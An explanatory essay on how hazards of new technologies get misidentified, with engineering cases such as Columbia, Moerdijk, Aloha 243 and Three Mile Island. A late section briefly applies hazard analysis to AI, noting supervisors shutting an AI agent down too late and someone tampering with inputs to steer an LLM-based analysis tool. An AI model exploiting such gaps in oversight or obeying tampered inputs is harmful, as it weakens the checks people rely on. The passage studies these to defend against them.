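# Misidentifying the hazards of a new technology: does attending to the wrong risks leave it unsafe?

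## What it means to get a technology's hazards wrong

Hazard identification is the step in safety work in which people list what could go wrong with a technology, before they estimate how likely each item is or build anything to prevent it. Engineers do it for reactors and aircraft, health ministries do it for epidemics, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it for their models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the usual order for advanced AI, in which people identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide how much risk is acceptable, and only then write the argument that the system is safe. Every later step depends on the list of hazards, so a mistake in the list carries through to all of them.

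People often misidentify hazards, and some of these mistakes have done serious harm. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had long studied influenza, but Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators who feared overfilling the cooling system reduced the flow of water to a core that was already running short of it. People who work on AI disagree about whether concern over a future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. All three cases raise the suspicion that attending to the wrong dangers leaves a technology unsafe. This is sometimes true, and it is fairly easy to state when, once the terms are defined.

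### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a leaking valve or an AI model that can write malware. A risk is a hazard weighed by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The liner is a safeguard, meaning anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. They write the relation symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards, and conclude that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as people like but never zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. The expected harm that remains with safeguards in place is the residual harm.

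Usage varies a little. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards, gives nearly the same definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm. In systems safety, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on for its lessons about AI, a hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. People who think of hazards as conditions will probably make a longer list than those who think of them as events, because they will list the corroded pipe and the unfilled inspector's post rather than just the explosion.

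### Four errors

People can get a list of hazards wrong in four ways. An omission leaves out a real hazard, as when parents gate the stairs but never think of the garden pond. A false alarm adds a hazard that is unreal or negligible. For example, a driver turns off his phone at the petrol pump for fear that it will ignite the fumes. Misranking means putting real hazards in the wrong order of importance, as when a traveller dreads the flight but gives no thought to the long drive to the airport. The fourth error is a wrong mechanism, where people name the right harm but misunderstand how it would come about. A cook who fears food poisoning may rinse raw chicken, although heat kills the bacteria and rinsing splashes them around the sink.

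Each error has a place in Kaplan and Garrick's formal definition. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions (what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what would follow), and so define risk as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Each row lists a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and its damage xᵢ. An omission is a missing row. A false alarm is a row whose true probability or damage is close to zero. Misranking comes from wrong values of pᵢ or xᵢ. When the mechanism is wrong, the row may give the right damage but misdescribe how it happens.

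Omitted hazards are hard to detect because nobody can check a list against things that are not on it. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of nuclear accident risks, argued that the possible scenarios are infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and propose adding a row called "other" to the list. Analysts would estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They would always have as evidence the fact that no "other" scenario has happened yet, since any that had would be on the list.

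The absence of unlisted accidents is much weaker evidence of safety for a new technology than for one with a long record. Suppose that analysts begin with no view about the rate of unlisted accidents and then see T years without one. They must still allow a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 3/T a year. After ten years without an accident, that threshold is about one accident every three years. An estimated rate of unlisted accidents can help someone decide whether to go ahead with a technology, but engineers can't use it to design specific safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick also reply that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too, so an incomplete list is not in itself an argument against reactors. This reasoning seems valid, but the list is presumably less complete for whichever option has the shorter history.

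### Two senses of "unsafe"

A technology may be unsafe because it does harm, or because nobody has good grounds to think it will not. People confuse these two senses, and a dispute about whether some neglected hazard makes a technology unsafe can go on for a long time because each side is using a different one.

Kaplan and Garrick recount a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Had anyone asked him whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said no. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and they doubt that "absolute risk" is ever more than somebody else's perceived risk. One can accept that about risk and still hold that the mailbox was dangerous, since a snake bites people who have never heard of it. ISO/IEC adopt a stranger definition of "safe", which is "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm" rather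 than protected from all hazards, as the public tends to suppose. This is a sensible standard for a manufacturer, but read literally, it lets a product with an undiscovered lethal fault count as safe, so overlooking a hazard could never make anything unsafe.

Some philosophers of engineering defend the sense that concerns grounds. *Safety and decision-making*, a set of essays, argues that reducing risk cannot fully account for the common principles of engineering safety, and that an adequate concept of safety must also include reducing uncertainty. In a recent example from AI, several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They acted because they lacked grounds for saying the models would not do this harm, even though they had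 not shown that the models would.

NASA reversed the usual burden of proof with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers asked for images of the damage and managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for them. To get the images, the engineers had to prove that the strike threatened the flight, which only the images could have helped them do. The Board remarked that engineers ordinarily have to prove that it is safe to fly, but here had to prove that it was unsafe. A lack of evidence therefore counted in favour of flying.

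Attending to the wrong risks affects the two senses of "unsafe" differently. If nobody has examined a hazard, nobody has grounds for confidence about it, and that alone makes the technology unsafe in one sense. Whether the technology will also do more harm depends on further facts.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that wrong attention leads to harm needs four premises:

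1. A serious hazard exists.
2. Only deliberate attention to that hazard would reduce it.
3. Effort that people spend on other hazards is effort that this one does not get.
4. Nobody corrects the mistake in time.

If all four hold, the technology stays dangerous, and better attention would have made it less so.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia comes close to being a case in which attending to the wrong risks left a technology unsafe. Foam that broke off the fuel tank could destroy the vehicle, and nothing else protected against it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it was an error to believe that foam damage to the heat-resistant tiles posed no danger to the wing. NASA spent its time and money on the problems it had classed as serious. It stopped launching, sometimes for months, when it found wiring faults or cracks in a fuel-line part, but it treated foam as a maintenance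 matter and never tested what foam would do to the leading edge of a wing. After a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster rocket in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after the flight on which Columbia was lost. The wiring faults were real dangers too, so NASA's mistake was ranking foam too low, not raising a false alarm about wiring. The Board put as much weight on schedule pressure, tight budgets and a hierarchy in which bad news got lost on its way up, and these might have led NASA to neglect foam even if it had ranked the hazard correctly.

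The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, the neglected hazard may be trivial, and then the people who complain of neglect are raising a false alarm.

Something other than deliberate attention may keep a hazard in check. A plant that holds no toxic gas, for example, cannot release any, even through pathways its designers missed. This is why ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the product itself, above guards and protective devices, and those above instructions to the user.

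The premise that people most often assume without checking is that effort spent on one hazard is taken from others. It has a reasonable basis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, cites the US government's AI risk framework, which says that organisations must triage because resources are finite, and ISO 31000, a widely used standard, which advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. An organisation that follows this advice will misallocate effort whenever it misjudges the expected harm. An older discussion from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, puts safety spending at the time at around $300,000 per life saved, and argues that anyone paying much more than that to reduce one risk could have achieved a larger reduction elsewhere. But the money would not necessarily have gone there. Alarm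 about one hazard sometimes brings in new funds and new people, and then the other hazards lose nothing. Whether crowding out occurs (a fall in attention or money for one risk because of a rise for another) has to be established case by case.

People may also correct the mistake in time. A small accident may reveal the hazard before a large one does, and ISO/IEC describe risk assessment as a process that people repeat. Much depends on how soon the warning comes and whether anyone can recover from the first serious harm.

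A safeguard can itself cause harm, and this fifth route requires none of the four premises. The cook with the chicken is an example. ISO/IEC warn drafters to make sure that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable one. Even when the hazard being addressed is real, the safeguard can leave the technology worse than if people had left it alone.

### Residual harm, with a worked example

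The argument becomes easier to test with quantities in it. Let Hᵢ be the expected harm per year from hazard i if nobody did anything about it, and let uᵢ be the share of that harm which the safeguards leave uncovered, from 0 (complete protection) to 1 (none). Then

residual harm = H₁u₁ + H₂u₂ + … + Hₙuₙ

The sum includes every hazard that exists, even those nobody has listed. Harm caused by the safeguards themselves would be an additional term. *Definitions and Terminology* traces the use of expected value to measure risk to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre.

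Suppose hazard A would cause 100 units of harm a year and hazard B would cause 20, and people have four units of effort to divide between them. Each unit halves the remaining harm from the hazard it is applied to, so a units on A and b on B leave 100 × 2⁻ᵃ + 20 × 2⁻ᵇ. Doing nothing leaves 120. Putting all four units into B leaves 100 + 1.25 = 101.25, while putting all four into A leaves 6.25 + 20 = 26.25. The best split, about 3.2 units on A and 0.8 on B, leaves about 22.4. At that split the two hazards have equal harm remaining, about 11.2 each. At any other split, shifting a little effort to the hazard with more harm remaining would reduce the total.

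All four errors fit into the same example.

| What people do | Effort on A | Effort on B | Harm left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Divide the effort in the best way | 3.16 | 0.84 | 22.4 |
| Overlook B (omission) | 4 | 0 | 26.25 |
| Overlook A (omission) | 0 | 4 | 101.25 |
| Spend two units on an imaginary third hazard (false alarm) | 2 | 0 | 45 |
| Take A for B and B for A (misranking) | 0.84 | 3.16 | 58.1 |
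| Misunderstand A, so that effort on it does nothing (wrong mechanism) | 3.16 | 0.84 | 111.2 |

Overlooking the small hazard leads to a loss of about 4 units a year, compared with about 79 for the large one, so omissions can differ greatly in how much they matter. Getting the mechanism wrong leads to the largest loss. It would also be the hardest error to notice from a budget, because the money appears to be going to the right hazard.

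The result depends just as much on the premises. Suppose that some general protection, such as a strong casing, already stops 90 per cent of A's harm. People who ignore A and spend everything on B are then left with 11.25 units of harm, against 7.1 for the best split, so their mistake is small. Without that protection, if the four units of money for B are new and A keeps four of its own, only 7.5 units of harm remain. And if people who have overlooked A notice after a year and change to the best split, they suffer the extra 79 units of harm once rather than every year, provided that they can recover from the first year's harm.

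The example assumes that the two harms are independent and can be measured in the same unit. It also assumes that a fixed total of effort can be divided between the hazards and works equally well on either, that protection against A neither reduces nor increases B, and that no safeguard does harm. Halving builds in diminishing returns, which are usual in safety spending, but the true returns could diminish faster or slower, and at different rates for each hazard. If A were nearly impossible to reduce, putting most of the effort into B would be right even though A is five times as large.

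There is also a serious objection to adding up expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they hold that a single number is not enough to describe risk. For example, a hazard that does 100 units of harm every year and one that has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing 10,000 both have an expected harm of 100 units a year. People can see how much harm the first does every year, but the second will most likely do nothing for decades, and those who ignore it can point to a clean record.

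## How hazards are identified and why some are missed

The worked example took hazards A and B as given, but with a real technology someone has to find the hazards first. Three of the best-known systematic methods engineers use for this are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each is based on a different idea of how accidents happen, so people who use only one tend to miss accidents that happen in other ways.

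A tank of ammonia is simple enough to illustrate all three. Ammonia is toxic, and many plants store it as a liquid under pressure. Suppose a lorry fills the tank through a hose and an inlet valve. A sensor measures the liquid level, and a controller closes the valve when the tank is nearly full. Surplus gas leaves through a vent line to a flare, which burns it, and a relief valve opens if the pressure still climbs too high.

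### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for process plants. Rausand (2005) describes it as a structured examination of a planned or existing process, in which a team from several disciplines works through a set of guide words. The team starts with drawings of the plant and a statement of what each section should do. For example, liquid ammonia should flow from a lorry to a tank at a set rate until the tank is nearly full. The team then combines each guide word with each quantity that describes the section, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level. Combining "more" with "level" describes an overfilled tank. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

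| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow into the tank | Inlet valve sticks shut | Delivery stops, with little danger |
| More | Level too high | Sensor reads too low | Liquid expands as it warms and may burst the tank |
| Reverse | Ammonia flows back to the lorry | Tank pressure exceeds lorry pressure | Lorry overfills |
| As well as | Air enters with the ammonia | Driver fails to purge the hose | Steel slowly cracks |
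| Other than | A different liquid arrives | Supplier sends the wrong lorry | Corrosion or a violent reaction |

At the end the team has a table like this for every section of the plant and a list of actions, such as fitting a second level alarm. Primatech, a safety consultancy, warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones. Members also have to know enough to fill in the last two columns. A team unaware that air can crack the steel would pass over that row. A more basic limitation is that HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, so no guide word leads the team to a danger in the intended design itself.

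### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from a list of parts. Analysts write down every way each part can fail and trace the effects to the neighbouring parts and then to the whole plant. The relief valve, for example, can stick open, which releases gas at once, or stick shut, which has no effect until the pressure rises. Analysts commonly score each failure for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. Designers use the table to see where they need a sturdier part or a spare.

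Analysts who consider failures one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. If a tank's sensor reads too low, a working relief valve limits the damage, and a stuck valve does no damage if the tank never overfills, but the two failures together can burst the tank. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A plant with 1,000 parts, each with one way to fail, has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three. Fault tree analysis finds some of these combinations by working backwards from an accident to what could cause it. Neither technique is much help in finding hazards that arise when every part works as specified.

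### STPA

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that this last kind of accident is becoming more important. Older methods rest on the assumption that accidents come from failing components or from deviations that lead to failures. But software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Leveson developed STPA, which treats safety as a control problem, to cover such cases.

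The analysts begin by naming the losses that they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. It can include managers and regulators as well as valves and software. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists the four possibilities, which for the command "close the inlet valve" look like this:

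- The controller does not give the command when the tank is full.
- The controller gives the command when it causes harm, for example by closing the valve so abruptly that a surge of pressure splits the hose.
- The controller gives the command too late, after the liquid has passed the safe level.
- The controller holds the command for too short a time, so that the valve reopens while the tank is still full.

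Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the controller might also close the vent line whenever the liquid is high, because liquid in the flare would be dangerous. If the tank is overfull on a hot day, this command traps gas that needs to be released, even though nothing has broken.

In 2014 a similar accident destroyed a reactor at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a shutdown to replace catalyst pellets, and they warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Leveson points out that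 no physical safeguard failed until the vessels burst.

STPA can also miss hazards, because analysts trace only the losses that they name at the start. The method gives no probabilities, so a team can end up with a long list of unsafe commands and little idea of which to deal with first. Leveson also had the benefit of hindsight when she analysed Moerdijk after the explosion. Before it, designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Analysts who shared that belief could have drawn the control structure correctly and still left a runaway reaction off the list. Leveson's remedy is to record such assumptions during the analysis and check later whether they still hold. Tests had once shown that the catalyst was unreactive, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. The remedy would probably have worked at Moerdijk if someone had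 thought to record the assumption.

### Tests of completeness

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list. Researchers can find out how incomplete a list is by comparing it with the accidents that later happened or with another team's list.

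In 2022, Jamal and colleagues compared HAZOP and STPA by checking their results against an accident at a fertiliser plant. Leveson considers this the most scientific comparison of the two methods. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had studied its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. Once the plant was running, it had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not cut off a supply of seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for this. A separate team then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. It identified the causes of the fire and the right corrections with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP study had used.

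This is good evidence that skilled people can follow HAZOP carefully and still omit a serious hazard, but weaker evidence that STPA is better. The researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP team was already known to have missed something, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on the main test. A fair trial would also include plants where the HAZOP team caught the problem, and would count the false alarms from both methods. The comparison covers only one fire at one plant, and the account comes from STPA's developer, Leveson, who acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

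*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage site. The site had ten pressurised tanks holding up to 100 tonnes each and a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes. The teams had the same documents and made one joint visit, but each used its own methods. Some started from possible accidents, some started from deviations and failures, as in HAZOP, and others used checklists. The scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazardous events.

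The teams agreed much less about likelihood. The highest estimate was 26 times the lowest for the rupture of a pressurised tank, and nearly 25,000 times the lowest for a break in the connection between a road tanker and its unloading arm. The six teams that estimated probabilities all ranked the catastrophic rupture of a road tanker among the least likely of the shared scenarios. The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and ranked the same event among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues caution that such a count means little unless someone also judges how good each safety barrier is. With a familiar technology, analysts seem to misrank hazards more often than they miss them.

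Agreement between the teams does not show that their lists were complete, because all seven might have missed the same hazard. They worked from the same papers, and the project left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which were important at Moerdijk. Ammonia storage is also an old technology with a long record of accidents. Seven teams studying a new technology would presumably agree less, or agree on a less complete list.

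Studies like these may also overstate how well people identify hazards in ordinary practice. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that operated offshore installations and found that their HAZOP studies differed substantially from the classical technique, even for conventional equipment. A hazard missed in a HAZOP study is therefore not always evidence of a flaw in the method.

### Boundaries drawn too narrowly

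People have to decide what to examine before they can look for hazards. Lauridsen and colleagues name practical constraints and the choice of boundaries among the reasons for incomplete analyses. In their own project, for example, when the teams estimated how often the main feed pipe would leak badly, one considered 10 metres of it and another considered 1,000 metres.

A hazard study can also leave out some periods of a plant's operation. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, claims that when a study misses a scenario, the client has usually declined to consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during these non-routine periods. The firm has an interest in selling longer studies, so its figure needs independent support. But the Moerdijk accident fits the pattern, since the reactor exploded during a restart.

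Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants, are the classic case of a hazard assessment whose boundary was too narrow in space. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could poison people in their homes. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley and other chemists working for General Motors looked for a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable, and found one in CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs are very unreactive, which made them safe in the home but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

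None of the three methods would have found this hazard if the analysts had limited the analysis to the refrigerator. A HAZOP team would have listed a leak and correctly noted that the gas harmed nobody in the room. A wider analysis probably would not have been enough in 1930, because scientists did not work out how chlorine destroys ozone until the 1970s. Still, anyone could have asked where such a stable gas ends up and found that nobody knew, even though this would not have identified the hazard.

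### Epistemic accidents

Analysts sometimes examine the right part of a technology but miss a hazard because they hold a false belief about it. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that proves false. His main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, this Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

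Engineers knew that metal fatigue causes cracks and thought they had two protections against them. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. If inspectors missed one, metal straps dividing the skin into ten-inch panels were meant to redirect the tear, so that a small flap would open and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. On flight 243, many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets, and they suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

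Boeing's engineers had tested the design by driving 15-inch blades through a pressurised fuselage to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and faulty bonding had let salt water in between its metal sheets. The engineers had designed the tests around the number of flights because they believed it governed fatigue, so the tests were poorly suited to revealing other causes.

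Downer argues from this that no test reproduces the world exactly, so engineers must judge which differences matter, using the same theories they are trying to test. Some of even the best-supported beliefs will therefore be false, and engineers cannot tell which until something fails. Downer concludes that some accidents are unavoidable, however well people organise their work, and that these accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems. They are also likely to recur until someone corrects the false belief behind them. Two Comet airliners, for example, broke up within four months of each other in 1954 from the same kind of fatigue.

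An obvious objection is that the Aloha accident was foreseeable. The sociologist Barry Turner had found that warnings went unheeded before the disasters he studied. The aviation industry knew that imperfections in some early 737s made their skins crack, and the US National Transportation Safety Board called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient. Downer answers that the airline claimed to have met every official requirement, and that few if any penalties followed. He adds that inspectors could have seen the small cracks without understanding them, because the cracks were harmless according to the accepted theory.

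Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different things. The warnings showed a hazard that engineers had already listed, but the engineers had the mechanism wrong. They knew that skins cracked, but not that the cracks would join up faster than inspectors could catch them. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that. But people did know about the bonding problem, and they knew that the test fuselage had been properly bonded. Even without knowing what would go wrong, someone could have pointed out that the tests did not cover the aircraft in service. The older 737s were already unsafe in the sense that there were not good enough grounds for confidence in them, and people could have discovered this before 1988.

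As Downer says, his general argument does not depend on Aloha. It makes it very likely that some epistemic accidents exist, but it doesn't show how many, and he accepts that many other accidents are preventable. Precautions can also protect people in accidents that no one could have foreseen. Most of the passengers on flight 243 survived partly because they were wearing seat belts, which protect people even if no one understands metal fatigue.

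### Applying the methods to AI

Developers usually test an AI model by giving it tasks and examining its answers. Even if every answer is acceptable, a hazard can arise from how the filters, monitors, identity checks and incident responders around the model interact. According to Mylius, as of 2025 the leading companies described looking for hazards through workshops, internal discussion and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method in any detail. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety argument covers every significant risk.

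Mylius tried STPA on a proposed arrangement for supervising an AI agent inside a company, and identified unsafe actions by the supervisors, such as shutting the agent down too late. Tests of the agent alone would not reveal these. However, the arrangement had not been put into practice, so there was no record of incidents to compare with the list. Mylius's best evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile comes from a pilot study of ordinary software at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was a judgement in hindsight, and the sample was small, with only two engineers at one company.

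*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse hazards. The hazards found include a call to the model that nobody logs, and two documents that the tool attributes to different versions of the model without warning. The written rules that govern the model may also change between runs, the tool may email a report that contains unresolved errors, and someone may tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis. Developers could score thousands of the model's answers without finding most of these hazards, because they arise before or after the model produces an answer.

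The researchers also had advanced language models run the tool on its own design. This makes the analysis cheaper, and they consider cost the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. But if the models are wrong about how such systems fail, the error can affect both the tool and the check on it, much as Boeing's theory of fatigue shaped the tests of its fuselage. A second analysis by people who do not rely on those models would be a better check.

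## How a well-studied hazard can hide another

People can also miss a hazard because they are busy with another. Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied unheeded warnings, called a well-defined danger a decoy when dealing with it distracts people from a worse one that is harder to define. A decoy can be a real danger, and people may handle it competently and feel safer as a result while the worse one grows.

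In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into the 1966 landslide of coal waste at Aberfan, the 1968 train collision at Hixon and the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre. He listed "distracting decoy phenomena" among the features these three British disasters shared, along with rigid institutional beliefs and neglect of complaints from outsiders. In his 1978 book *Man-made Disasters*, he placed decoys in what he called the incubation period, the time before a disaster when events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed.

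### The level crossing at Hixon

On 6 January 1968 an express train from Manchester to London hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton electrical transformer over a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire. The collision killed eleven people and injured 45.

According to the official inquiry (Ministry of Transport, 1968), British Railways had recently replaced the crossing's gates with automatic half-barriers. An approaching train set off flashing lights and then the barriers, and the fastest trains arrived 24 seconds after the lights began. Once the lights began, no signal could stop the train in time, so drivers of exceptional loads had to telephone the signalman before crossing. A roadside notice gave this instruction.

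The transporter's driver, Mr Groves, did not see the notice, and he was thinking about the overhead wires. His load stood 16 feet 9 inches high, and a policeman had told him that a sign ahead limited headroom to 16 feet 6 inches. Electricity could arc to the load if it came too close to the wires. Groves could have lowered the load, but he slowed from about four miles an hour to two so that his crew could judge the gap by eye. *It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022), a blog post summarising Turner's book, identifies the fear of arcing as the decoy. On this account, the hauliers were so intent on the wires that they never considered that a train might hit a long, slow vehicle.

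The evidence given to the inquiry only partly supports this. Groves did slow down because of the wires, but he would have crossed at about three miles an hour anyway, because the road was narrow and he usually did so with such loads. The transporter was 148 feet long and had 30 feet of crossing to clear, which takes about 61 seconds at two miles an hour and 40 seconds at three. A train was dangerous if it set off the lights after the transporter had started across and reached the crossing before the transporter had cleared it. With 24 seconds of warning, a train could do this by setting off the lights during a period of about 37 seconds at two miles an hour, or 16 seconds at three. About 26 trains a day used the line, so if they came at random times, the chance of a collision was roughly 1 in 90 at two miles an hour and 1 in 200 at three. Worry about the wires therefore roughly doubled a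 danger that already existed at his usual speed.

Groves also wrongly assumed that something in the mechanism would stop a train while his load was on the line. A colleague, Mr Cromwell, had taken a transformer over the same crossing a month earlier. He was worried about the wires too, so he asked his police escort to telephone the signalman and check the clearance. Signalmen had instructions to refuse permission to cross when a train was on its way, so a call about the wires could have protected the load from trains as well. It seems that a driver could worry about arcing and still cross safely, depending on how he acted on that worry.

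Turner's idea fits the managers better than the driver. They had all checked whether the load would fit, but none had asked how long it would take to cross. The transport chief at English Electric, which owned the transformer, passed the crossing about once a week. He had confirmed that the headroom and width were sufficient, but he never looked into how the barriers worked. The Ministry officials who set routes for heavy loads were mainly concerned with protecting bridges. Before an earlier load, they had asked the transport chief about clearance under the wires, and nobody had told them which crossings were now automatic.

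The haulage firm, Robert Wynn and Sons, had received a clear warning fourteen months earlier, when one of its lorries grounded on an automatic crossing at Leominster and the driver dragged it clear just as an express passed behind him. The firm complained to British Railways that trains arrived only 7 to 10 seconds after the lights began. A railway manager replied that British Railways had considered the risk of a vehicle stalling on a crossing and found it too remote to take seriously. Wynn's directors knew about the short warning time, and they knew that their transporters took about a minute to cross. But they went on thinking about stalled vehicles, and they told the inquiry that they had never considered one that kept moving but was too slow to clear the crossing in time.

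The railway manager's letter did not mention the telephone rule. According to Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* (1968), British Railways officials had known that large vehicles on the crossing were a hazard. Attention to the well-studied hazard may explain why the hauliers did not work out the danger for themselves, but not why people who already knew about it failed to tell them.

### Aberfan

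At Aberfan in South Wales, a tip of mining waste slid into the village and buried its school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Tips had slid before, and people outside the mining organisations had foreseen the danger. But those responsible for the mine shared a belief that tips were harmless and that mining was dangerous for other reasons. *It takes hard work to create chaos!* uses Aberfan to illustrate Turner's points about rigid beliefs and ignored outsiders, but its example of a decoy is Hixon.

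On this evidence, Aberfan looks more like a plain omission than a case of one hazard hiding another. Every organisation is always dealing with some hazard, so after a disaster it is easy to call that hazard a decoy, as one could with the other dangers of mining. That explains the oversight only if people would have paid more attention to the missed hazard had they not been occupied with the other one. There is some evidence for this at Hixon, and more at Three Mile Island.

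### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops, so the core overheats if too much water escapes. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, found that regulators and the industry had looked for the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in a huge pipe carrying cooling water. They studied such breaks diligently, designed plants to withstand them, and came to believe they did not need to analyse "less important" accidents.

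At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the reactor had one of these lesser accidents. The Kemeny Commission reconstructed the main steps:

- Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should. The valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water.
- When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and water began to escape. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.
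- Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system.
- The water level in the pressuriser was high, and the operators feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
- The leak continued for more than two hours. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the protective metal around about 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed.

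The operators' action was reasonable given what they believed. In normal running, a high level in the pressuriser means the system has plenty of water, and operators learned to keep the level within limits because a completely full pressuriser makes the pressure hard to control. But with a leak at the top of the pressuriser, water moves towards the opening and steam forming elsewhere pushes more water after it, so the level can rise while the core is running dry. Overfilling was a second hazard that hid another, this time from the operators. It was familiar and they had a gauge for it, and by guarding against it they caused the damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

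### How the large break affected preparations

The control room made the operators' task harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Instruments showed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but none indicated directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The Kemeny Commission suggested that "perhaps" these faults came from concentrating on large breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much about them. Designers who expect operators to have no part in responding to an accident have little reason to plan a control room around what operators will need to know.

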